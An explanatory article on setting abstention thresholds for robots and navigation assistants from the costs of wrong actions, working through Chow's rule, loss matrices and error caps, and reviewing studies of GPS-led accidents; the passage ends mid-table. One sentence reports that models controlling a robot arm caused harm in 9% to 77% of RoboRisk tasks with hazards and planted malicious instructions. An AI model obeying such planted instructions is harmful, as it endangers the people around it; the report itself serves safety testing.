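# When a Robot or Navigation Assistant Should Decline to Answer: Setting the Threshold from the Cost of a Wrong Action

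## What it means for a robot or navigation assistant to decline

An embodied agent is an AI system whose outputs lead to movement in the physical world, either through its own body or through a person who follows its directions. Household robots, satellite navigation and guidance apps for blind pedestrians are examples. An embodied agent declines, or abstains, when it does not act on its best answer and instead asks a question, gathers more evidence, refuses or stops. Long before household robots existed, statisticians studied the same choice in programs that sort inputs into categories and called it the reject option.

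Suppose a person asks a home robot whether the bathroom floor is wet. The robot has not been in the bathroom but answers that the floor is dry, and the person walks in and may slip. The case comes from *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a test of questions that a robot should not answer. The robot's answer could cause a fall even if the robot never moves. It could instead have gone to look, or told the person that it had not seen the room.

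An earlier visit to the bathroom would not have been enough by itself, because a floor that was dry at eight may be wet at nine, after someone has showered. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (Grid Robotics, 2026) argues that a robot's reasoning must distinguish between what it observes, what it infers and what it does not know, and must account for the age of each observation. "Dry" was at best an inference from the fact that floors are usually dry, and the listener could not tell it from a report of something seen.

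### From observation to movement

A robot acts on its answer through layers of software. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes three: a reasoning model that interprets the request and decides what to do, a set of skills such as grasping or route-following, and a fast controller that drives the motors and keeps the body stable. If someone asks for the red cup, the robot finds it in its camera image, grasps it, carries it to the table and puts it down. Any of these steps can go wrong. In one of the paper's examples, the cup's handle hides the grasp point, and the grasping skill reports success while the wrist camera shows the cup still on the shelf. The reasoning model can also decline to continue at any step, by having the robot look from another side, ask a question or stop. A single errand therefore involves several decisions about whether the evidence is good enough.

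A satnav calculates a route from its position, a map and reports of traffic and closures, then gives instructions by arrow and voice for the driver to carry out. In September 2026 Google Maps showed the A9, a main road in Scotland, as closed when it was open, and sent drivers down a single-track country road. *À cause d'un bug, Google Maps envoie de nombreux automobilistes* (Loupia, 2026) reports that residents of three Perthshire villages could not leave their homes, and *Google Maps Glitch Wreaks Havoc In Scotland* (deCourville, 2026) describes days of major traffic problems. The detour may well have been sensible if the A9 had been closed, so a confidence figure for the route calculation alone could have been high but useless. A useful figure would also have had to cover the closure report. Drivers can spot some errors themselves, but they can't see from a junction whether the road is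 open ten miles ahead.

Pedestrians and cyclists, like drivers, follow spoken guidance as they travel. Google's *Gemini in navigation is now available for walking and cycling* (2026) announced that the conversational assistant in Google Maps had been extended to both groups, who can ask it open-ended questions along the way.

An assistant for a blind pedestrian works with less certain inputs, and the listener has fewer ways to check them. In *Time-Aware Assistive Navigation*, Kuribayashi, Shangguan and Ohn-Bar (2026) describe a system that receives video from a forward-facing camera, a noisy location and a coarse plan from an ordinary map, which software reduces to one of seven commands such as "turn left". A model that takes images and text turns these inputs into a short spoken instruction, and the person takes a step. Kuribayashi and colleagues found that such models commonly confuse "left"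 with "right". *Are Large Vision-Language Models Ready to Guide Blind and Low-Vision Individuals?* (2025) reports that one model told a user to turn left "in the 1 o'clock direction", which is ahead and to the right. An attentive listener would notice that contradiction, but could not tell from the instruction alone that a model had said "left" instead of "right".

Zandi, Ashrafi and colleagues (2026) point out in *From White Canes to Edge AI*, a review of 108 studies, that satellite guidance cannot make up for a failure of the camera model because it does not detect obstacles. One wearable system in the review detected only 67% of drop-offs. A missed hazard can injure the user, yet none of the studies specified any guarantee about how its system would fail.

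### What changes when an answer becomes an action

*Designing for Doubt* (2026), a paper on software agents, distinguishes a chatbot's mistake, which the user notices and discards, from an agent's mistake, which has already changed something outside the conversation. The distinction is useful, but the bathroom case shows that it depends as much on the listener as on the software. Someone who asks because they cannot see the floor will discover a wrong answer by stepping on the floor, so the answer is as hard to take back as a motor command.

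Many physical actions cannot be undone. *Physical AI* (2026) gives the example of a laboratory robot that mixes in the wrong reagent. Even in a milder failure, such as a cap slipping while the robot handles a vial, moving the arm back does not reseat the cap or fix threads that may be half undone. The robot should therefore resolve any doubt before taking an irreversible step. Programmers can confine an AI system that writes and runs code to a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the effects of mistakes. *Towards the Harness of Embodied Agents* (2026) observes that physical actions cannot be sandboxed, so the checks have to come first. Thea, the robot software described there, takes a fresh sensor reading before the base moves and blocks the movement if no immediate direction is safe.

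According to *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), six frontier models controlling a robot arm caused harm in 9% to 77% of the tasks in RoboRisk, depending on the model. RoboRisk is a test with 92 simulated tasks and 13 physical ones. The tasks include hazards and planted malicious instructions, so these figures don't measure how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use.

Checking also takes time, and the surroundings can change meanwhile. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took 7.7 seconds per decision on the hardest routes of RT-Safe, a simulated city that keeps running while the agent deliberates. A pedestrian walking at about 1.4 metres a second covers more than ten metres in that time. Models that took longer to respond collided more often. A system that declines in order to reason further may therefore reach the correct answer too late, which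 is one reason designers leave emergency reactions to simpler software that does not wait for the reasoning model.

Declining to act can also be dangerous, depending on what the robot does instead. *Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (Gaus, Charaja and Haeufle, 2026) simulated a robot that had to go left, straight or right to get through a narrow passage, and that handed over to a fallback when it was too uncertain. Collisions rose substantially when the fallback was to drive straight on rather than wait safely. Which fallback is safe also depends on the robot's body. A factory arm bolted to the floor usually becomes safe when someone cuts its power, but a walking humanoid falls over, and the fall can be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop, as Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision* explains. The International Organization for Standardization is drafting a separate standard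 for machines that must actively keep their balance, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*.

When a navigation assistant does nothing, it is usually silent, and silence is often correct. In the simulated walks that Kuribayashi and colleagues built with advice from mobility guides, the right output was no instruction in 79.1% of samples. Guides stay quiet at intersections in particular, so that the walker can listen to the traffic. If the assistant also falls silent when it has lost track of the kerb, the walker cannot tell that anything is wrong. Declining by silence then in effect tells the walker to carry on, because a walker who hears nothing will generally keep going.

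### Confidence, threshold and coverage

Suppose a robot receives 100 requests. For each one, it produces an answer and a *confidence*, the probability it assigns to that answer being right. Its operator sets a *threshold* of 0.9, and the robot declines any request where its confidence is lower. The robot acts on 80 of the requests, and 4 of those 80 answers are wrong.

*Coverage* is the share of requests on which the robot acts, here 80%. The *executed error rate* is the share of the answers it acted on that were wrong, here 4 out of 80, or 5%. Dividing the 4 errors by all 100 requests would give 4%, but a robot could lower that figure just by acting less often, without becoming more reliable when it does act. The *fallback* is what the robot does with the other 20 requests, such as waiting, asking or stopping.

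Neither figure shows whether the threshold is a good one. Suppose that, of the 20 answers the robot held back, 8 would have been wrong and 12 right. A robot that always acted would then have made 12 errors. The threshold prevented 8 of them, but it also stopped the robot from handling 12 requests correctly. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on the cost of a wrong action compared with the cost of declining, so the threshold should be set from these two costs.

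The comparison works only if the confidence figures mean what they appear to mean. *Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and how often the answers are right: of all the answers given with a confidence of 0.9, about nine in ten should be correct. If the robot's average confidence on the 80 executed answers was 0.95, one would expect 4 errors, which is what happened. With an average of 0.99 one would expect fewer than one, and the robot would be overconfident. A threshold of 0.9 would then let through answers that deserved a lower number. (A match on average is only a first check, since overconfidence on some requests can cancel out excessive doubt on others.)

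Real systems can be much worse than this one. Gaus and colleagues tested a classifier that recognises everyday activities in video from head-mounted cameras. When it acted on every input, 36.5% of its answers were wrong. When it acted only on the tenth of cases in which it was most confident and left the rest to the fallback, 19.9% of its answers were still wrong.

### Three reasons to decline

In the bathroom case, the robot should decline because it does not know, but there are other reasons to decline. In *Know Your Limits*, a survey of abstention in language models, Wen, Yao and colleagues (2024) trace these reasons to the model's knowledge, the query and human values. A robot may therefore decline because it lacks the answer, because the request is ambiguous or impossible, or because the act is forbidden.

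More evidence can resolve doubt that comes from a lack of knowledge. For example, a robot that doesn't know whether a floor is wet can look at it and answer once its confidence in "wet" or "dry" rises above the threshold.

When a request is ambiguous, the sensible response is to ask a question. *CATWAY* (Derner, 2026) gives the example of "Put a bolt in tray 1" in a workshop that stocks three types of bolt. The robot may recognise every bolt with near certainty and still not know which type the person wants. Looking more closely will not help, because only the person has that information. A robot that doesn't recognise the ambiguity can waste a lot of effort. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a user did not specify which pillow to check, and the robot wandered around the house.

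Impossible requests need different treatment because they have no right answer, so a confidence figure doesn't apply. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (Yeke, Temirel and colleagues, 2026) defines abstention for robots as withholding execution. Its examples include "Put the keyboard inside the cup" and a request to turn off a monitor that is already off. Some requests are impossible only because of the robot's own limits. A robot with only a camera cannot find out what is in a closed box, while one with a gripper may be able to open it.

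Forbidden acts include breaking a safety rule and, in Derner's scheme, obeying a person who is not entitled to give the order. Yeke and colleagues treat harmful requests as a separate problem and leave them out of their test. This is reasonable, because a robot that is 99% sure it has understood a dangerous instruction and can carry it out is more dangerous than one that is unsure.

A confidence threshold directly addresses only the first of these grounds, lack of knowledge. Wen and colleagues make the same point about language models: whether a query has an answer, and whether it fits with human values, are hard to express as confidence. They propose three scores between 0 and 1, for answerability, confidence and values. The system declines outright if any score is zero and answers fully if all are one. Otherwise, the designer chooses how to combine them. That choice needs care because with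 a weighted average, one of the options they mention, high confidence could make up for a low values score.

The other two grounds can also be expressed as probabilities. Derner's system estimates how likely an instruction is to be clear, ambiguous, infeasible or unsafe, and then chooses between executing, asking and refusing. This helps when the robot is unsure which kind of request it faces. The estimates do not supply the rules, however. In Derner's system, the safety rules are included in the scene description before the model estimates anything.

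## Deriving the threshold from the cost of a wrong action

In the 1950s C. K. Chow, an engineer at the Burroughs Corporation, studied machines that read numerals printed in magnetic ink on cheques. Worn print and electrical noise sometimes made a numeral hard to identify. The machine could then guess or reject the character for a person to inspect. In 1957 Chow worked out which choice has the lower average cost, and in 1970 he stated the result in the compact form that engineers now call Chow's rule. Agrawala's *Machine Recognition of Patterns* (1977) reprints both papers. The same reasoning applies to a robot or a navigation assistant because the calculation requires only the probability that an answer is right and the costs of the possible outcomes.

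### Chow's rule

Suppose that a correct action costs nothing, a wrong action costs C_w and declining costs C_d. Let p be the probability that the system's best answer is right. If the system acts, it pays nothing with probability p and C_w with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_w. If it declines, it pays C_d either way. Acting is therefore cheaper when

(1 − p) × C_w < C_d

Dividing both sides by C_w and rearranging gives

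p > 1 − C_d/C_w

The right-hand side is the threshold. If a wrong turn delays a driver by 20 minutes and stopping to check takes 2, the threshold is 1 − 2/20, or 0.9. At exactly 0.9, both choices cause the same average delay.

Correct actions are rarely free, since even a successful errand takes time and battery power. If a correct action costs C_c, the expected cost of acting becomes p × C_c + (1 − p) × C_w. Requiring this to be less than C_d gives the general form of the rule:

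p > (C_w − C_d)/(C_w − C_c)

This holds as long as a wrong action costs more than a correct one. If following a correct instruction took the driver 1 minute, the threshold would rise from 0.9 to 18/19, or about 0.95, because declining would now cost only 1 minute more than acting correctly.

A benefit counts as a negative cost. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes a marking scheme for tests of language models in which a correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. Putting C_c = −1, C_d = 0 and C_w = t/(1 − t) into the general form gives a threshold of exactly t. An examiner who wants answers only above 0.9 must therefore deduct 9 points for each mistake. (For a threshold of 0.75 the paper lists a penalty of 2, but its own formula gives 3.)

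Adding the same amount to all three costs, or multiplying them all by the same number, doesn't change the threshold. A designer can therefore work in minutes, money or arbitrary points, and needs to know only how many times worse an error is than declining, with both measured from the cost of a correct action. A system should never act if declining costs the same as a correct action, and it should never decline if declining costs as much as an error, which can happen when stopping is dangerous.

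The table below gives the threshold for several cost ratios, with a correct action costing nothing.

| Cost of a wrong action ÷ cost of declining | Threshold | Correct actions lost per error prevented, at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.8 | 4 |
| 10 | 0.9 | 9 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 99 |
| 10,000 | 0.9999 | 9,999 |

The last column follows from treating confidence as the probability that an answer is right. Of 100 answers at 0.99 confidence, about one is wrong. Declining all of them prevents that one error but loses 99 correct actions. If an error is 100 times as bad as declining, the system does equally well whether it acts on all 100 answers or declines them all.

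For a yes-or-no question, a system with a ratio of 2 never declines, because the likelier answer always has a probability of at least 0.5. Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2021), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, therefore follow most earlier work in assuming that the cost of declining is less than half the cost of an error.

High thresholds can be expensive in coverage. Chow's 1970 paper works through a case with two equally common categories whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. If the centres of the curves are two standard deviations apart, a system that always answers is wrong 15.9% of the time. Chow's formulas then give the following results:

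| Threshold | Coverage | Executed error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 67% | 6.8% |
| 0.9 | 48% | 3.7% |
| 0.99 | 10% | 0.5% |

The executed error rate is well below 20%, 10% and 1% respectively, because the threshold is the lowest certainty at which the system acts, and most of the answers it acts on are more certain than that. Chow proved that with true probabilities, the executed error rate can't exceed one minus the threshold. He also showed that the first refusals prevent the most errors, and that each further reduction in errors requires more refusals than the last. A designer who finds that a threshold of 0.99 leaves a robot idle nine times out of ten probably needs a better sensor, since lowering the threshold would only replace idleness with errors that the designer has already judged too serious.

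### When some errors cost more than others

A single threshold is enough only if all errors cost about the same. Suppose that declining costs 5. A guidance app is 97% sure that a crossing is clear, and an error would cost 1,000. The expected cost of acting is 0.03 × 1,000 = 30, so the app should decline. A home robot is 80% sure that the mug on the shelf is the one its owner uses, and fetching the wrong mug would cost 10. The expected cost of acting is 0.2 × 10 = 2, so the robot should fetch it. A shared threshold of 0.9 would get both cases wrong. Chow's formula, applied to each case, gives thresholds of 0.995 for the crossing and 0.5 for the mug.

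The decision to answer should therefore depend on the expected cost of acting, which is only partly determined by confidence. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (Franc, Prusa and Voracek, 2021) states that a classifier should find the answer with the lowest expected loss and decline if that loss is greater than the cost of declining.

Errors can also differ within a single question. Chow remarked in 1957 that reading a four as an asterisk may be less serious than reading it as a nine, presumably because an asterisk in the middle of a sum of money is easy to spot. His original scheme gave every possible misreading its own cost. The usual way to set out such costs is a loss matrix, a table giving the cost of each possible response in each possible situation. For the robot that is asked whether the bathroom floor is wet, it might look like this:

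| Response | Floor is wet | Floor is dry |
|---|---|---|
| Answer "dry" | 1,000 | 0 |
| Answer "wet" | 0 | 10 |
| Decline | 5 | 5 |

A false "dry" may cause a fall, while a false "wet" only makes someone wait or fetch a mop. If q is the probability that the floor is wet, the expected cost is 1,000 × q for answering "dry" and 10 × (1 − q) for answering "wet". With a cost of 5 for declining, the robot should say "dry" only if it is more than 99.5% sure that the floor is dry (q below 0.005), and "wet" only if it is more than 50% sure that the floor is wet (q above 0.5). Otherwise it should decline.

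The likeliest answer can also be the worst response. If q is 0.3, the floor is probably dry, but saying so has an expected cost of 300, compared with 7 for "wet" and 5 for declining. A robot with no option to decline would do best to say "wet" while judging the opposite more likely. (A better design would let it say that the floor may be wet, which is a way of declining.)

The cost of declining can also vary from one input to another. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (Cheng, Cao and colleagues, 2023) allows for this and extends the rule to answers that are quantities, such as a distance, where error is a matter of degree. If the loss is the square of the error, the system should decline whenever the variance of the true value, given what the system has observed, exceeds the cost of declining. Suppose a guidance app estimates the distance to a kerb with a standard deviation of 30 cm,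 which is a variance of 900 cm². If its designer considers declining as bad as an error of 20 cm, the cost of declining is 400 cm² and the app should decline. However, squared error is a poor measure for a kerb because it penalises overestimates and underestimates of the same size equally. A walker who expects the kerb to be further away than it is may step off it unprepared.

### When the costs are unknown

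Designers often can't fill in such a table. Franc and colleagues note that the cost of declining is hard to state when it is measured in different units from the cost of an error, such as seconds of delay versus injuries. But Cheng and colleagues argue that in many real settings a cost is easier to supply than a target for how often to decline. For embodied agents, the difficulty is mostly in estimating the cost of errors. An operator can time the delays, but will have seen few falls and may not know how bad the next one would be.

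One alternative is to cap the executed error rate and then act as often as the cap allows. *Learning When to Say "I Don't Know"* (2022) describes this as maximising coverage subject to a minimum accuracy on the accepted cases. A cap is easy to explain to a regulator or a customer, but it applies to an average, so a robot can act on dangerous cases if it also acts on enough easy ones. Suppose the cap is 5% and a robot receives 100 requests. On each of 90 requests it has a 2% chance of being wrong, and on each of the other 10 a 32% chance. If it acts on all 100, it can expect 1.8 + 3.2 = 5 errors, which just meets the cap even though ten of the actions each had a 32% chance of being wrong.

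Franc and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The best policy under an error cap is still a threshold on each case's expected loss, but that threshold lies at or above the cap, so the riskiest cases accepted can be riskier than the promised average. The threshold also moves with the mix of requests. If the robot's owner starts giving it more easy errands, it can accept more of the risky ones under the same cap, although those are no safer than before.

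An operator can instead cap the share of requests that the system declines and minimise errors within that limit. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) recommends this where nobody can put a precise cost on declining but capacity to handle the declined cases is limited. The paper credits Chow's 1957 work with solving this version as well. The method would suit a fleet of delivery robots with one remote operator who can handle a tenth of their requests. However, a cap on declined requests does not control risk. In fog, when the robots may have good reason to doubt a third of their answers, they would still have to act on most of the doubtful ones. On a clear day, they might call the remote operator about requests they could have handled safely.

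The two kinds of error can also have separate cut-offs. Suppose a camera system scores each stretch of pavement for how likely it is to contain a drop-off. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows, for every possible cut-off, the share of real drop-offs the system would catch and the share of safe pavement it would wrongly flag. A designer uses the curve to pick two cut-offs. The system warns when the score is above the higher one, reports that the way is clear when the score is below the lower one, and declines to answer when the score is between them.

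Some versions of this method still need costs. According to *MOBA* (2019), Tortorella's version needs the costs of correct answers, errors and refusals, while Pietraszek's, which caps the total share of cases declined, needs only the costs of the two kinds of error or the ratio between them. In *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown*, Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) avoid using costs by capping the share declined separately for each category.

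Experiments by Guan and colleagues show why an overall cap can mislead. One dataset contained 335 examples of a rare category and 3,842 of a common one. With an overall cap of 30% and equal error costs, Pietraszek's method declined 73% of the rare examples and only 27% of the common ones. It correctly identified 26% of the rare examples it did classify. With a 30% cap on each category, Guan and colleagues' method declined 28% of the rare examples and correctly identified 83% of the rest. A drop-off detector with the first set of results would rarely give a warning, yet its overall rate of declining would look reasonable. Separate caps prevent this, but they work only for questions with two answers, and they don't limit how often the system is wrong. The designer also has to choose the two caps, and allowing fewer refusals for drop-offs than for safe pavement already involves a judgement about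 which matters more.

### The objection that injury has no price

Many people will object that a broken hip can't be expressed as a number of delays. The objection is partly practical. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* accepts that the ideal penalty for a mistake might reflect the likely real-world harm, but calls this impractical because the harm depends on the problem, the application and the users. A wet floor, for example, is a nuisance to one person and a serious danger to another. The objection is also moral, since measuring a fall in delays implies that saving enough minutes could justify a fall.

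One reply is that any threshold implies a cost for errors, even if the designer never states one. By Chow's formula, if a correct action costs nothing, a threshold of T implies that an error costs 1/(1 − T) times as much as declining. Someone who chooses 0.95 because it sounds safe has therefore treated an error as 20 times as costly as declining. The formula also gives an implied cost when nobody has chosen a threshold. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), Gemma 27B, a language model from Google, could decline questions but was not told how sure it should be before answering. Over 1,000 trials, it became more likely to decline than to answer only when its confidence fell below about 38.6%. It therefore behaved as if a wrong answer cost about 1.6 times as much as declining. That ratio might be tolerable in a quiz, but few people would choose it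 for a robot that guides someone across a road.

The implied penalty for an error depends on what a correct answer is worth. If a correct answer earns a point and declining earns nothing, the same threshold implies a penalty of only 0.63 points. The formula therefore shows the trade-off the system makes, but not how much it values harm in absolute terms. People can debate that trade-off without putting it in terms of money. For example, a designer can ask users how many unnecessary stops they would accept to prevent one fall, which is the question behind the last column of the cost-ratio table.

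This reply shows that a trade-off is unavoidable, but not who should make it. A delivery company bears the cost when its robot stops, while the harm falls on pedestrians when it fails to stop. If the company sets the figures for both, it has a reason to understate the harm of an injury. Publishing the implied ratio would at least let the people at risk see it.

A designer can instead leave some outcomes, such as injury, out of the calculation and rule them out with a fixed limit. Giving injury an infinite cost would not achieve this, because the threshold would then be 1 and the robot could never do anything that carried any risk of injury. Chow ran into a similar problem in 1957 with an error-free reading machine, which rejects a character unless only one numeral could have produced the signal. The machine works if the noise has strict bounds, so that a smudged four might resemble a nine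 but never a one. If the noise follows a bell curve, any numeral could have produced any signal, and the machine rejects everything.

A workable limit therefore has to depend on something the robot can check. For example, the robot software Thea blocks the base from moving when its sensors find no safe direction. No saving of time can outweigh this limit, and the cost calculation applies only to the movements that remain. The limit makes the robot somewhat less useful, because it will occasionally stop a harmless movement. The sensors can also miss an obstacle, so some risk of injury remains, and the threshold still has to account for it. Fixed limits answer the moral objection for the clearest dangers, but the other risks still have to be weighed.

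### What the rule assumes

Chow's derivation treats p as the true probability that the answer is right. If errors cost 100 times as much as declining, the threshold is 0.99. Suppose a system assigns a probability of at least 0.99 to a group of answers, but only 95% of them are right. The expected cost of acting on one of these answers is 0.05 × 100, or five times the cost of declining, even though the system followed the rule.

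Errors in the probabilities also undermine the use of one threshold for all answers, even where the costs are equal. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then no longer gives the best balance of errors and refusals, and proposes separate thresholds for different categories. Separate thresholds make sense if, for example, a camera system is overconfident about glass doors but not about wooden ones. Sousa and Cardoso (2018) note in *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* that estimating a probability is harder than telling two categories apart. But the rule doesn't require an exact probability. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that with a threshold of 0.8, probabilities of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Building an estimate that is reliable near the threshold is a separate task from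 choosing the threshold.

The rule also assumes that the costs are known. If a designer can only put rough odds on how bad an error would be, the correct figure is the average cost, which can be far from the typical one. For example, if nine wrong directions in ten cost 10 and the tenth costs 1,000, the average is 109. If declining costs 5, the threshold is then about 0.95, whereas using the typical cost of 10 would give 0.5. A designer who has seen only minor errors is likely to set the threshold much too low.

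Finally, the rule applies to one decision at a time. This was reasonable for cheques, where misreading one numeral does not make the next one harder to read, but a robot's errand is a chain of steps. Suppose an errand has ten steps, the robot has a 0.995 chance of getting each one right, and a failure at any step costs 100 and ends the errand. Declining costs 1 and also ends it. Each step has an expected cost of 0.5, so under the rule the robot proceeds every time. But if the steps fail independently, the whole errand has about a 4.9% chance of failure and an expected cost of 4.9, while declining at the start would have cost 1. The robot should compare the cost of declining with the risk of all the remaining steps, not just the next one.

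## What GPS-led accidents show about the cost of confident wrong directions

Chow's rule requires a figure for the cost of a wrong action. Few robots have worked among the public long enough for anyone to estimate it, but drivers have followed satnavs for many years, and journalists have described what happened when the directions were wrong. A satnav generally gives every instruction in the same voice, whether the map data are good or poor, so a driver can't tell from an instruction whether to doubt it.

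### How researchers built the record

Lin, Kuehl and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding "Death by GPS"*, carried out the first systematic study of these accidents. They contacted police departments and safety agencies in the United States and Germany and found that no official database existed. They therefore collected and classified news reports, as public health researchers do for rare events that nobody records separately, such as collisions between cars and wheelchairs.

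The team searched LexisNexis, a news database, for English-language stories from 2010 onwards and found 408 relevant articles. Many were opinion columns that described no particular accident, and some covered the same accidents. Two researchers read all 408 and kept 158, each about a different incident. Two coders trained in geography and computer science then classified each report by seriousness, type of incident, weather, road surface, whether the driver was local and what had gone wrong with the technology. Both coded the same 40 articles to check their consistency. For the technical cause, they scored 0.79 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

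The incidents divide by seriousness as follows:

| Most serious outcome | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Death | 44 | 28% |
| Significant injury | 23 | 15% |
| Damage, legal trouble or similar | 52 | 33% |
| Significant inconvenience | 39 | 25% |

Fifty-two people died, two of them children. The paper lists 45 fatal incidents in its text but 44 in its table. The lower figure is probably right, because the four rows then add up to 158.

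Ninety of the incidents were crashes. In another 31 the vehicle got stuck, for example in remote country or on a railway line. There were also 25 long detours, 7 cases of driving on the wrong side of the road and 5 of trespassing. Of the crashes, 57% involved a single vehicle, compared with 15% in a representative sample of crashes reported to US police. Collisions with buildings, walls, guardrails and low bridges made up 42% of the crashes in the study but less than 2% in the police sample. Bad directions would produce this pattern, since a lorry sent under a low bridge hits the bridge rather than another vehicle. The comparison is loose, though, because a reporter is more likely to ask about the satnav when a lorry is wedged under a bridge than when two cars collide at a junction.

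The coders could tell where the driver came from in about 100 of the 158 incidents, and 78% of those drivers were non-local. Lin and colleagues conclude that non-local drivers run a substantially greater risk. The figure can't establish that by itself because, as the paper acknowledges, people use navigation more when they are away from home. If non-local drivers made 78% of all journeys with a satnav, their risk would be the same as anyone else's. But the figure shows that the person receiving a wrong direction often has no local knowledge to check it against. One woman who drove into a swamp told a reporter, "I don't know the area at all".

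The death toll needs correcting before it is used to estimate the harm from wrong directions, because distraction played a part in 21 of the fatal incidents, nearly half. One driver hit and killed a pedestrian while adjusting her GPS, and another killed a cyclist while zooming in on the map. The directions may have been correct in both cases. These deaths resulted from using a screen while driving, and a system that declined to give directions whenever it was unsure of the route would not have prevented them.

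### What happened on the road

A Canadian couple in rural Nevada chose the "shortest path" option on their navigation device. The route included a road that got little maintenance, and they got lost. They were stranded for 49 days, during which the husband died. As far as the report shows, the device did what they had asked, and the path may well have been the shortest. High confidence in that calculation would not have been evidence that their car could get through.

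Another driver reached a roundabout at night, and her device told her to take the first left turn. The correct turn was the first legal left, but the first left she reached was a freeway exit ramp. She drove up it into oncoming traffic and died. In her case the planned route may have been sound, but the instruction was too simple for the junction.

A British couple and their children spent four days stranded on an unsealed road that torrential rain had turned to mud. They had followed their GPS device because they thought the route was a significant shortcut. An unexpected turn off the main road can indicate either a shortcut or bad data.

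Similar accidents have continued since the study. Philip Paxson drowned in Hickory, North Carolina, on 30 September 2022, when his car went off a collapsed bridge. Schoenbaum (2023), in *A man allegedly drove off a collapsed bridge*, reports that the bridge had fallen nine years earlier and that nobody had repaired it. State troopers found no barriers or warning signs. The North Carolina State Patrol said that neither local nor state officials maintained the bridge and that the original developer's company had dissolved.

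Paxson's family sued Google for negligence in September 2023, along with several property companies that it says are responsible for the bridge and the land beside it. The suit alleges that Google Maps directed him across the bridge and that several people had warned the company about it. One resident used the app's "suggest an edit" feature in September 2020, and Google confirmed by email that November that it was reviewing her report. The family says that Google then did nothing. A Google spokesperson expressed sympathy and told Schoenbaum that the company was reviewing the lawsuit. When Schoenbaum wrote, no court had ruled on the allegations.

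On 19 November 2023, Google Maps offered drivers returning from Las Vegas a shortcut that turned out to be a dirt track in the Mojave Desert. *Google Maps les envoie en plein désert, 5 000 dollars de dégâts* (Pujol, 2026) puts the damage at $5,000. Google apologised, but an Arizona sheriff warned the public about the app again in summer 2026.

Navigation apps have misled hikers too. Steacy (2026), in *Google Maps said a hike would take 5 hours*, reports that rescuers in British Columbia warned against planning hikes with the app after it misled a party about an extremely challenging trail. Santa Maria (2026) gives the size of the error in the title *Google got a BC hike wrong by nearly 9 hours, rescuers warn*. An estimate like that can leave people on a mountain after dark even if every turn is correct.

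In the cases so far, the app treated a bad road as good or a hard trail as easy. In September 2026 it made the opposite error, showing the A9 as closed when it was open. Two-way traffic filled the single-track detour, and some drivers had to reverse out. deCourville adds that others sped along it, endangering residents. Google said it had fixed the problem. The app had made the same kind of error in Germany in June 2025, when it showed several motorways as closed during a busy holiday period.

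### From the worst outcome to an average cost

News reports show how bad a wrong direction can be, but not how often one does harm, because nobody counts the wrong directions that end in a U-turn and a few lost minutes. The threshold depends on the average harm from an error, so the missing count matters a great deal.

Suppose that a harmless wrong direction costs 5 times as much as declining, and that a serious accident costs 100,000 times as much. The threshold then depends on how rare the accidents are:

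| Wrong directions per serious accident | Average cost of a wrong direction | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 105 | 0.99 |
| 10,000 | 15 | 0.93 |
| 100,000 | 6 | 0.83 |

A designer who considered only the lost minutes would set the threshold at 0.8, while one who read only the news reports would put the cost at 100,000 and set the threshold at 0.99999. At that higher threshold, the app would give no directions on most journeys. We can't tell from the study which row is closest to the truth.

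The study's 158 incidents are also an unknown share of all such incidents. Journalists may prefer fatal accidents, which would exaggerate the share of deaths. But when a driver dies alone, there may be no witness to report that the satnav was involved, so some deaths are missed. Nearly all the articles (97%) came from the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, New Zealand or Australia. More than a billion people use navigation systems, according to *Preventing GPS-caused traffic chaos*, an article from the Swiss National Science Foundation (SNSF), but dividing the 52 deaths by a billion users would not give a meaningful rate, because the deaths come from only part of the world and part of the news. Lin and colleagues add that navigation devices have probably saved many lives, for instance by guiding people to emergency help. An app that declined to give directions too often would lose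 some of that benefit.

The record is more informative about how the cost differs between roads. Lin and colleagues found more strandings among the incidents on dirt roads than chance would explain, and severe weather had a similar effect. This shows what kind of trouble dirt roads tend to lead to, which a designer needs to know to estimate the cost of an error there. A wrong turn in a town usually leads to another street, but a wrong turn onto a remote track can leave a family without help for days. The finding doesn't show how often a dirt road leads to trouble.

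Wrongly avoiding a bridge usually does far less harm than wrongly sending a driver over it. Suppose someone reports that a small bridge has collapsed. If the app avoids the bridge, the driver makes a detour, which we can count as a loss of 1. If the app uses the bridge and the report is true, the loss may be 100,000. Avoiding the bridge is then the better choice whenever the chance that it has collapsed exceeds 1 in 100,000, and even one unconfirmed report from a stranger would normally raise the chance above that. On these figures, the app should have removed the bridge in Hickory from every route as soon as the first report arrived, and the report could have been reviewed later.

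An app should require stronger evidence before it marks a trunk road as closed than before it stops routing drivers over a minor bridge. Wrongly marking the A9 as closed sends heavy traffic down a lane that can't carry it, which does far more harm than one driver's detour. If the road really is closed and the app misses it, drivers who reach it will usually find barriers and signs.

### Which errors a system could have caught

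A threshold can prevent an accident only if the system has some evidence that its directions may be wrong. Lin and colleagues identified technical causes for only 120 incidents, because many news stories gave too little detail. The causes and counts in the table below are from the study, while the last two columns are inferences from how such software works.

| Cause | Incidents | Could the software notice? | Useful response |
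|---|---|---|---|
| Missing or wrong facts about a road | 64 | Yes if missing; not from the map alone if wrong | Leave the road out, or ask about the vehicle |
| Unclear spoken or displayed instructions | 18 | Sometimes, from the layout of the junction | Choose a simpler route or describe the turn better |
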